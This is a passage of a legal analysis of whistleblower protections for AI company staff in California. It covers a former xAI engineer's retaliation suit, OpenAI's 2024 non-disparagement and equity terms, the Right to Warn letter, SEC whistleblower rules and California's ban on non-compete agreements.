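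Since the complaint, the press has reported no formal answer from the companies, no other court filing and no trial date. Kim seems to have continued making his case outside court. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that a former xAI engineer, evidently Kim, told a New York City Council hearing about Grok's risks and his dismissal.

### Why he did not rely on SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect three and a half months after Kim's dismissal. California courts do not apply a new statute to earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly intended that, and nothing in SB 53 suggests that intent. Kim does not invoke SB 53 in any of the suit's five claims.

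SB 53's rules would have helped Kim with only part of his case. By the summer of 2025 he was collecting data on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so he would probably have been a covered employee, free to report a serious enough danger without pointing to a broken law. But racial bias in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so he would still have needed the older law for his bias report, the best documented of his complaints.

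### What Section 1102.5 requires

An employee who sues under Section 1102.5 must show that he disclosed information to a permitted recipient, or that the employer believed he had done so or might do so. Permitted recipients include government agencies, people with authority over the employee, and other employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must also have had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule.

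The employee's belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong, and he need not have cited a statute when he spoke up. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a prosecutor had told his superiors that he doubted the guilt of a man charged with murder and recommended dropping the case. A California court of appeal held that he did not have to say expressly that he thought the county was breaking the law. This matters to Kim because engineers rarely cite statutes to their managers. But there must be some law that the employee could reasonably have thought the company was breaking. In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), another court of appeal held that the section does not cover debatable differences of opinion about policy. xAI could argue that the right amount of safety testing is that kind of disagreement.

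Kim reported only inside the company. Section 1102.5 has covered internal reports since 2014, and several of the people he told clearly qualify as recipients, including Ba, who was his supervisor, Musk, and the head of legal. It is less clear that Hendrycks qualifies, because an outside adviser may be neither an employee nor a person with authority over Kim. This matters little if Ba received the same information.

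By July 2025, reporting risks was Kim's job. The same 2014 amendments protect a disclosure whether or not making it is part of the employee's duties, so an employer can't defeat a claim by arguing that a safety researcher who reports a safety problem is only doing his work. Without that rule, the section would be nearly useless to evaluators and safety staff, who learn about problems because the company pays them to look. The company can still judge the quality of a researcher's work and dismiss him for doing it badly, if that is the real reason.

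xAI might also say that Kim told his managers nothing new. Ba had heard the warnings about weapons before, and after 8 July anyone with an account on X could see what Grok was capable of. *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) closes off that defence. A bartender at a nightclub in Orange County told the owner that he owed her wages for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The court of appeal thought that she had not "disclosed" anything, because the owner already knew that he had not paid her. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a report can be a protected disclosure even if the recipient already knows the facts. Otherwise an employer that broke the law deliberately would have been freer to punish complaints than one that broke it by accident.

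### Proving why the company fired him

A dismissed employee seldom has direct evidence of the employer's motive, so the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code assigns that burden in the same two steps as SB 53. The employee must first show that his report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

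For years many courts ignored Section 1102.6 and used a test from federal discrimination law, under which the employee had to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that Section 1102.6 applies instead and that an employee need not disprove the employer's reason. Wallen Lawson, who sold PPG's paint in Lowe's stores, had reported that his supervisor told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal judge rejected his claim because he could not show that this explanation was a pretext, and on appeal the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court which test applied.

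Kim would therefore have to show that his reports contributed to Ba's decision, even if it had other causes, but not that his project was working out. If Hendrycks confirms that Ba kept changing his explanation, xAI will find it harder to meet its heavier burden of proof.

Kim's own account also supports another explanation for his dismissal. He says that three days earlier, he was with Musk when Musk questioned whether Ba understood the company's model evaluations. Ba may have fired Kim out of embarrassment or rivalry, which Section 1102.5 does not forbid. Kim would answer that this motive is hard to separate from retaliation, since he was in that meeting to report on the safety project. If xAI relied on the rivalry as its defence, it would have to persuade a jury that a co-founder's resentment was a "legitimate" reason.

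The timing also gives Kim some legal help. SB 497, a California statute that took effect in 2024, created a presumption in the employee's favour if the employer punishes him within 90 days of protected activity. The employer can rebut it with evidence of another reason. The presumption is part of Section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also covers conduct that Section 1102.5 protects, and Kim's second claim is under Section 98.6. The 90 days before his dismissal began on 17 June 2025, so they include his July warning about biological weapons, his August report and his September update to Musk, but not his complaints of December 2024 and January 2025. How the presumption fits with Section 1102.6 is not well settled. Kim may not need the presumption much, since xAI dismissed him three days after his last report.

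Neither rule helps Kim show that his reports were protected. The 90-day presumption, for instance, concerns the link between a protected report and a dismissal, so a judge who decides that no report was protected would not apply it.

### Connecting AI dangers to existing laws

Bullock and Arnold (2025) wrote in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they submitted to the governor's experts in their own names, that Section 1102.5 already protected staff at AI companies who reported violations of the law. They thought a new law would probably be redundant unless it also covered serious dangers that break no law. Kim has to fit his warnings into the existing protection for reporting violations. His lawyers list AI and internet regulation, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and arms and explosives, and his warnings fit some of these areas much better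 than others.

Consumer protection looks like the most promising ground for Kim's claim. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbids a company to claim that a product has characteristics or benefits it lacks. Kim says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate when his research showed otherwise. The company promotes Grok as "truth-seeking", and by August 2025 he had written findings that the latest model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups. An engineer could reasonably think that a company deceives its customers if it keeps selling the model under that label.

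Even this link has weak points. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight quotes no advertisement that promised an unbiased model, and courts often treat vague praise of a product as salesmanship that no reasonable buyer relies on. The firm's account of what Kim told his managers in 2025 hardly mentions customers, and it makes the connection to consumer law only in the legal argument. Kim did not need to name the statute at the time, but he did need to believe that the law was being broken. His emails and the August report will probably show whether he did.

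The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates another statute, so that word adds little where claims under other statutes fail. "Fraudulent" largely repeats the consumer claim. "Unfair" matters more because it can apply to a practice that no other statute forbids. If releasing a dangerous model is unfair to the public, then almost any serious warning about a model becomes a report of a violation, and the gap that Bullock and Arnold described nearly disappears. That breadth would make the argument very valuable to AI employees, but it may also lead a judge to resist it, since the legislature would hardly have needed to argue for months over which lawful dangers SB 53 should cover if Section 1102.5 already covered them all.

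Kim's discrimination argument relies on a statute that seems to give it little support. His lawyers cite Section 11549.63 of the Government Code, which states that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. The passage they quote states a principle but imposes no duty on a private company and sets no penalty, so it's hard to see how xAI could have violated it. California's civil rights laws do impose duties on businesses, and a chatbot that served customers worse because of their race might well break them. Kim's lawyers do not name those laws, and their account leaves it unclear whether Grok treated its users differently or only spoke differently about various groups.

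The Government Code passage may be more useful for Kim's third claim, wrongful termination in violation of public policy. That claim requires a fundamental policy set out in a constitution, statute or regulation, and a declaration of principle could arguably be evidence of such a policy even if nobody can violate it. His lawyers also use the passage this way.

Kim's warnings about weapons were the most serious, but they have the weakest link to existing law. His lawyers cite a federal statute on explosives and weapons of mass destruction, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B), which makes it a crime to give someone information on making such a weapon while knowing that the person intends to use it in a federal crime of violence. They say Grok would give this information to users whom xAI "knew or had reason to know" were planning violence. But the statute requires knowledge, which is a higher standard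 than "reason to know," and a company that answers millions of strangers automatically seldom knows what any one of them intends. Kim was also warning about what Grok could do, not about any particular user or answer, so a court might find that he described a risk of future crimes rather than a violation.

Kim's lawyers name no statute on internet regulation, but they describe how Grok generated sexual images of real people, including minors, without their consent, which led to lawsuits and official investigations in several countries. These events may persuade a jury that Kim's judgement was good, but because they came after his dismissal, they can't show what he reasonably believed in September 2025.

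Kim's most concrete allegation of law-breaking does not directly support his retaliation claim. He says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented the model Grok Code 1 to avoid testing required by European Union rules, and that Musk had to intervene. Section 1102.5 covers violations of local, state and federal law, but not European law. A California employee who reported that his company was deceiving European regulators would therefore have to identify an American law that the deception also broke.

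Kim needs only one protected report that contributed to his dismissal. The August report on bias is the best candidate, because it was in writing, went to lawyers who could investigate it, and came within weeks of the dismissal. His chances may therefore depend on a complaint about a chatbot's prejudices, although the danger that alarmed him most was mass death.

An engineer at xAI would have broader grounds for a retaliation claim today. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's revenue counts toward SB 53's threshold, so xAI is probably now a large frontier developer. If so, any employee could report a breach of xAI's published safety framework as a violation of law.

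### What Kim could recover

Remedies are better settled under Section 1102.5 than under SB 53. An employee who wins can recover lost pay and benefits, damages for emotional distress, and lawyers' fees. SB 497 also made clear that the civil penalty of up to $10,000 goes to the employee. Kim asks for all of these except the penalty, which he does not mention. He also asks for punitive damages, which require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. When the defendant is a company, someone senior, such as an officer, director or managing agent, must have committed or approved the wrong. That is often the hardest part for an employee to prove, but a co-founder fired Kim.

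Lost shares are probably the largest item in Kim's damages. He was among the first few dozen employees of a company that SpaceX later absorbed, and he sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, which Reuters described as the largest ever. He alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his share awards from vesting. This is the basis of his fifth claim, breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. That claim is difficult for an at-will employee to win. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that the duty cannot turn at-will employment into a secure job, though it left room for claims that an employer fired someone to cheat him of compensation he had already earned. Unvested shares may not count as earned. If Kim wins on retaliation, he can seek damages for the lost shares without relying on the good faith claim.

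Kim's fourth claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs obtain court orders and recover money or property that the defendant took from them, but not damages. His request for punitive damages under this claim will therefore probably fail. His earnings at the Center for AI Safety will reduce any award for lost salary.

### Arbitration

Many American employers require new staff to agree to private arbitration. The hearing is usually closed, there is no jury, and the decision is hard to appeal. *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration* (Berg, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court let stand an arbitration that Tesla, another of Musk's companies, had won against a former employee who alleged racial discrimination, because he had not met the "high bar" for overturning an award.

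In 2019 the California legislature barred employers from requiring workers to sign arbitration agreements as a condition of employment, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the ban. The agreements must still meet the minimum standards set in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000). The arbitrator must be neutral and able to grant every remedy that a court could, the employee must be able to obtain adequate evidence, the decision must be in writing, and the employer must pay the costs peculiar to arbitration. An employee can win a retaliation claim in arbitration, but the public and the state may learn nothing from it. If employment law gives California leverage mainly by revealing information, a valid arbitration clause removes much of that leverage while leaving the employee's rights formally intact.

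It is not known whether Kim signed an arbitration clause. His lawyers mention an employment agreement and demand a jury trial, which suggests they see no obstacle to a trial or expect to overcome one. They don't describe the agreement's terms for resolving disputes, but a plaintiff has no reason to volunteer them. If there is an arbitration clause, xAI must ask the court to enforce it, and a company that spends too long litigating first can lose the right to arbitrate.

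xAI has certainly tried arbitration against its customers. On 22 October 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send a Grok subscriber's suit over automatic renewals to arbitration, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). The judge found that the sign-up page had not given him reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. An employee would find this argument much harder to make, because people usually sign their employment contracts, and a software engineer can be expected to have read his.

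State agencies are not parties to these agreements and can bring their own cases, as the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the Labor Code, did in *Kolla's*. An employee normally has a year to complain to the commissioner, and Kim's year ended in September 2026. The commissioner can also investigate without a complaint, but investigating an AI company would take time from the wage cases that occupy the office.

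### Where Kim worked and where the companies are based

Kim lived in Mountain View and worked in Palo Alto, both in Santa Clara County. He says xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto, but it is a Nevada corporation, according to its lawyers in a separate case (Winston & Strawn, *xAI OpenAI Trade Secrets Lawsuit complaint*, 2025). SpaceX has its headquarters in Starbase, Texas.

California's Labor Code applies because Kim worked in California and was dismissed there. xAI's incorporation in Nevada does not change this, nor does its purchase by SpaceX, a Texas company, five months after the dismissal. Moving xAI's headquarters out of California now would not affect the claim either. Kim is also suing SpaceX, alleging that it took on xAI's liabilities along with its assets. If he is right, SpaceX may have to pay for a breach of California employment law that happened before it owned xAI.

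xAI could not easily have used a contract to move the dispute out of California either. Under Section 925 of the Labor Code, an employee who mainly lives and works in California can void a term required as a condition of the job if it would send a dispute arising there to another state or deprive the employee of California law's protection. The main exception is for employees whose own lawyers negotiated the term. No such statute protects customers. When a Grok user in California sued over privacy, xAI asked the court to transfer the case to Texas under its terms of service. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*, the court refused in August 2026 only because neither version of the terms had been conspicuous enough to bind the user.

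The location of xAI's headquarters does affect which court hears the case. A defendant generally cannot move a suit based on state law to federal court if it is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff filed. A company is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. Because xAI is based in Palo Alto, Kim's suit should stay in the Santa Clara court. Had the company moved to Texas before June 2026, it could probably have taken the case to federal court, where the judge would still have applied Section 1102.5, as federal judges had to in *Lawson*.

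## OpenAI's 2024 departure agreements

Devin Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees faced a larger threat, because they could lose shares that had already vested unless they promised never to criticise the company. Retaliation law is of limited help here because it mostly covers what an employer does to someone who has made a report, while OpenAI's terms discouraged people from speaking at all.

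### Vested and unvested equity

AI companies pay researchers largely in equity, either shares in the company or options to buy shares at a low price. A company usually awards equity when it hires someone, but the employee earns it gradually, often over four years. Equity is "vested" once earned and "unvested" until then, and people who leave normally lose the unvested part. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court upheld a plan of this kind, reasoning that an employee who resigned early had not earned the stock. Employees think of vested equity, however, more like salary they have already received.

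Staff at a private company cannot sell vested shares on the stock market, so they usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff. A company that decides who may take part can therefore make someone's vested equity almost worthless to them without cancelling it.

### What OpenAI asked of departing staff

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, and former staff said little about why people were leaving. Piper (2024) offered an explanation in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published by the news site Vox on 17 May. OpenAI's departure agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the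 terms, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing.

William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned that February, later testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI gave the agreement to every departing employee and that those who did not sign would lose all their equity (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

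Leaked documents that Vox published on 22 May showed that OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases it gave people seven days. One who asked for two more weeks received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him that he could not take part in future tender offers. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity also allowed it, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

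California lawyers might have found several faults in these terms. For example, a contract normally requires each side to give something, and letting a person keep what she already owns is usually not enough. OpenAI could have answered that its founding documents had attached this condition to the equity from the start.

The threat could work even if a court would have rejected it. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in vested equity and thinks she has a 90% chance of keeping it after a lawsuit. Refusing to sign would still cost her $200,000 on average, before legal fees, and she might wait years for the outcome. If she signs, she gives up only the freedom to speak, and anything she might have said would mostly have benefited other people. The agreement also contained a general release of existing legal claims against the employer, so someone who had already suffered retaliation could sign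 away the right to sue over it.

### What the company withdrew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing this should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox found Kwon's signature on a letter requiring departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity, and Altman's, from April 2023, on the founding documents. The signatures make Altman's denial harder to accept but do not prove it false, since executives do sign long documents without reading every clause.

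On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a departure agreement. It also said it would not enforce terms against disparaging the company or soliciting its staff, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his vested equity, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

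OpenAI made one exception to the release, for "mutual" agreements in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees. The exception may matter even if it applies to few people, because senior employees, who often know the most, are the most likely to have negotiated a mutual promise.

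OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. This was a prediction about people who join competitors, and it did not address people who criticise the company. In July, five U.S. senators asked Altman to commit to removing any power to penalise critics by excluding them from tender offers. OpenAI's reply repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, but did not answer the senators' request about tender offers. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Kwon also pledged again in the reply not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones.

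### What California law already said

Three California laws already limited departure agreements in 2024, but none clearly protected a former employee who criticised the safety of a lawful product.

Section 1102.5(a) forbids employers to adopt rules against reporting suspected violations of law, including in testimony to a public body that is holding a hearing or investigation. A lifelong ban on criticism with no exception for such reports would probably break this rule. But the section protects only reports of suspected violations, and much of what Saunders told the Senate might not have qualified. He testified that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, steal its most advanced models, but such weaknesses are not always illegal.

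Section 232.5 of the Labor Code is broader in one respect, because it does not limit whom employees may tell. It forbids employers to make them sign away the right to disclose information about working conditions, which can include talking to a reporter. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), a California court of appeal allowed Google employees to pursue claims that the company's confidentiality rules violated this section and Section 1102.5, rejecting the argument that only the federal labor board could hear them. Working conditions could include an understaffed safety team or pressure to rush tests, but almost certainly not a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

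Ifeoma Ozoma, who had spoken publicly about discrimination at Pinterest despite a confidentiality agreement, helped promote the Silenced No More Act, which the legislature passed in 2021. The act voids any term in a separation agreement that stops an employee from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", including harassment, discrimination and other conduct the employee reasonably believes to be unlawful. An agreement with a non-disparagement clause must state that the employee may still disclose such acts. The employer must also tell employees that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally just meet that minimum.

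A company can comply with the act and still silence staff about most AI risks by including the required sentence about unlawful acts and forbidding all other criticism. The act also lets employers protect trade secrets and confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace. Legislators were thinking mainly of harassment and discrimination, and a court would have to decide whether misleading customers about a model, for example, happens "in the workplace".

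Federal labor law also offered some help. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering ordinary staff a severance agreement with a broad ban on criticism. The decision does not cover supervisors, and a board with new members can reverse it.

### The 2025 law on "stay-or-pay" contracts

California has since restricted another way employers use money to control people who leave. Assembly Bill 692, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, forbids "stay-or-pay" terms in contracts made on or after 1 January 2026. Under these terms, a worker who leaves must repay a debt to the employer or pay a penalty, fee or cost. A worker can sue for her actual losses or $5,000, whichever is more.

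The law covers signing bonuses but permits repayment terms under certain conditions. The terms must be in a separate agreement, and the worker must have five business days to consult a lawyer. The repayment period cannot exceed two years, and the amount owed must fall as time passes. The worker must also have the option of receiving the bonus at the end of the period instead, with nothing to repay. A researcher who took a $1 million bonus with a two-year term and resigned after 18 months would owe at most $250,000. She would owe nothing if the company dismissed her for reasons other than misconduct. A fired whistleblower would therefore not have to repay her bonus on top of losing her job, unless the company could show that her disclosure was misconduct.

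It is less clear how far the law applies to equity. Losing unvested shares on departure probably remains lawful, since the worker has not yet earned them and repays nothing. Taking away vested shares because someone resigned looks much more like a penalty for leaving. OpenAI's threat falls between the two. The company tied the loss to refusing to sign, but only departing workers faced that choice, so a court could treat it as a penalty for leaving. Barring former staff from tender offers is even harder to fit into the statute, because it delays a sale without charging the worker anything. The exception for signing bonuses refers to "monetary" payments, so a company that gave shares at hiring and demanded them back might be unable to use it.

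### Securities rules and the 2024 complaint

Federal securities law gives some employees a stronger right to speak to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* notes that the SEC has penalised companies for clauses in standard separation agreements even without evidence that a company enforced the clause or that anyone stayed silent because of it. Because the SEC can act on the text alone, the rule can help even when the people affected are afraid to come forward.

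On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about a complaint against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. Congress created these awards, which can reach 30% of the money the agency collects, to offset the risk of reporting. The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics* adds that staff allegedly needed the company's authorisation before going to the authorities. Senator Grassley (2024), who later proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. OpenAI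 replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public.

The SEC still enforces the rule. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes a May 2026 settlement with Foot Locker, whose separation agreements had required departing staff to waive whistleblower awards. The complaint about OpenAI alleged a similar requirement. The SEC has brought such cases against private companies as well as public ones. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reads the Foot Locker case as a sign that enforcement has survived the change of administration. The penalty was modest. *SEC Enforcement* (2026) puts it at $148,000 for agreements with about 148 people, or about $1,000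 each.

The rule is also of limited use to AI staff because it covers only possible securities violations. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous must connect the danger to investors, perhaps by showing that the company misled them about its safety testing. This becomes easier as AI companies sell shares to the public and have to describe their risks in formal filings.

### The Right to Warn letter

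The open letter that AI employees published on 4 June 2024 grew out of the same complaints. Its signatories, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be ignoring them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the accompanying allegations as thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the agreements might have kept him from saying more. That September, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told the Senate that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a joint safety board. She may have been describing the same episode.

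*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) reproduces the whole letter, including its four requests to AI companies. Companies have made the most progress on the request to abandon agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism and to stop using vested benefits against critics. OpenAI has released most former staff from such agreements. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to impose such clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and to let them disclose that a clause existed. These promises are voluntary, and companies can change their policies. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent protected reports, but it does not stop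 companies from prohibiting public criticism. Jacob Coxon criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026, which suggests that practice has changed for at least some staff.

The signatories also wanted a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. SB 53's internal channel meets part of this request, but the law does not require companies to open it to former employees, involve an independent organisation or have anyone outside the company verify that it is anonymous. Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed anonymous reports of breaches of the company's own safety commitments. Outsiders have had little chance to compare such procedures. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies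 to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

In their other two requests, the signatories asked companies to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against anyone who made risk-related confidential information public after other processes had failed. They accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. California law does not require companies to do either, and Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses does not cover confidential information. A company could now argue that SB 53's channel is the adequate process the letter described, while the signatories could reply that it lacks the independent organisation they asked for.

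Signing the letter does not seem to have ended anyone's career. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reports that Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and that Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, now work at Anthropic. They are sought-after researchers, so their experience may be a poor guide to the risk for junior staff.

### Whether to protect warnings to the public

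The best argument for protecting public warnings is that officials may have no power to act on a private report of a danger that breaks no law, while a public warning can lead legislators to change the law and customers to leave. OpenAI's case gives this argument some support, because the company abandoned its terms within a week of the first press report, while the complaint to the SEC brought no visible result. However, the leaked papers were contracts, which didn't help anyone misuse a model, and publishing many documents about how models work could.

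Security is the main reason for caution about public disclosure. Had Saunders published details of OpenAI's security weaknesses before they were fixed, he would have shown thieves how to steal GPT-4. Evaluations of biological or cyber capabilities pose a similar problem because evidence that a model is dangerous may itself include dangerous instructions. Employees can also be wrong. A regulator can check an accusation privately before anyone suffers for it, but a company may lose customers over a false public claim long before it can respond.

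Lawmakers elsewhere have protected some public disclosures. US federal employees may go to the press unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids the disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was removing marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who go public after reporting to the authorities and seeing no appropriate action, usually within three months. It also protects people who go public immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

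The European approach is close to what the Right to Warn signatories asked for, and California could add it to SB 53. A covered employee who had reported a catastrophic risk to the attorney general and received no adequate response could warn the public, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. This would deal with much of the security objection but less of the worry about mistakes, because a report can go unanswered when an official has found no danger as well as when nobody has looked into it. The attorney general would therefore need enough technical staff to assess each report and explain the result to the employee before the deadline.

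## California's ban on non-compete agreements

A researcher who warns the attorney general or the public about a model may be fired even when the law forbids it, and a lawsuit can take years to compensate her. Her losses in the meantime depend on how soon she can start another job. In many American states, a non-compete agreement could bar her from working for competitors for about a year, and nearly every suitable employer for someone who trains frontier models is a competitor. California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872.

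### What the law forbids

American courts traditionally enforced a non-compete agreement if its terms were reasonable, which usually meant that it did not last too long or cover too wide an area. Many states still follow this rule. California's legislature replaced it with a ban in the 1872 Civil Code, then moved the ban to the Business and Professions Code in 1941. The current wording, in the California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024), voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind".

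Companies long argued that this left room for narrow restrictions, until the Supreme Court of California settled the question in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm. The agreement he signed in 1997 let him join a competitor after leaving. However, he could not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served for 18 months, or solicit any client of his office for 12 months. Andersen broke up in 2002 after prosecutors indicted it over the Enron scandal, and the bank HSBC offered Edwards a job. Andersen would free him from the agreement only if he gave up all claims against it. He refused, partly because he expected clients to sue him and wanted Andersen to cover his costs. Andersen fired him, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

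Andersen argued that the statute voided only contracts that shut a person out of a profession altogether. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had read it that way. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, reasoning that the legislature could have limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. An AI company therefore can't make a non-compete enforceable by keeping it short or narrow. A six-month ban on working on language models would be void even if it let the researcher work on robotics.

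*Edwards* also affects equity. The court relied on *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), which voided a pension plan term that ended a retired employee's payments because he joined a competitor. The Ninth Circuit had since upheld an IBM term that cancelled an employee's stock options if he joined a competitor within six months, but it relied on the exception that the state court later rejected in *Edwards*. A company that cancelled vested shares because a researcher had moved to a rival would probably lose in a California court.

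The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In one case, a court of appeal enforced a non-compete against an employee who had sold all his stock in the company for $500,000. This could matter in AI, where large companies often buy start-ups for their staff and a founder who sells can expect the deal to include a non-compete. But an employer can't easily arrange a stock sale just to qualify for the exception. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), another court of appeal refused to enforce a non-compete against a doctor whose employer had required him to buy some of its shares.

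A void non-compete can still intimidate an employee who doesn't know it is void, and until 2024 a company risked little by including one. The legislature then added two sections to the Business and Professions Code. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful, and an act of unfair competition, to include a non-compete in an employment contract. It also required employers to write individually by 14 February 2024 to current staff, and to anyone employed after 1 January 2022, to tell them that any such clause was void. Section 16600.5 lets employees sue for damages and recover their lawyers' fees. It also declares these contracts unenforceable wherever the parties signed them, though courts in other states do not have to agree.

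At the same time, the legislature wrote *Edwards* into Section 16600 itself, which now voids a non-compete "no matter how narrowly tailored". It also made clear that the ban covers contracts that the worker is not a party to, such as a promise between two companies not to hire each other's staff. Silicon Valley has a history of such deals. In 2015 Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle engineers' claims that the companies had agreed not to recruit from one another.

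### The failed federal rule

For a few months in 2024, the rest of the country seemed likely to join California in banning non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, had proposed a near-total ban in January 2023 and issued a final rule in May 2024. The FTC estimated that one in five American workers, about 30 million people, had signed a non-compete. On 20 August 2024, a federal court in Texas blocked the rule two weeks before it would have taken effect. The FTC, under new leadership, voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals. It removed the rule from the federal regulations in February 2026, according to its *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026.

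FTC chairman Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, called non-competes potentially "pernicious" but argued that Congress had never given the agency power to ban them and that it should sue over abusive ones instead. The day before, the commission had acted against Gateway Pet Memorial Services, a national business it accused of using non-competes to hold back competitors. The federal rule depended on an agency's reading of a century-old statute, whereas California's ban is itself a statute, so a change in agency leadership cannot undo it. But an engineer who moves from Palo Alto to Texas, where courts enforce reasonable non-competes, may lose that protection.

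### The cost of speaking up

A hypothetical researcher earns $1 million a year and thinks there is a 30% chance that her employer will dismiss her if she reports a danger. If she could join a competitor one month after being dismissed, she would miss about $83,000 in pay, so her expected loss from reporting would be 30% of that, or $25,000. If a non-compete kept her out of work for twelve months, she would miss the full $1 million, and her expected loss would be $300,000.

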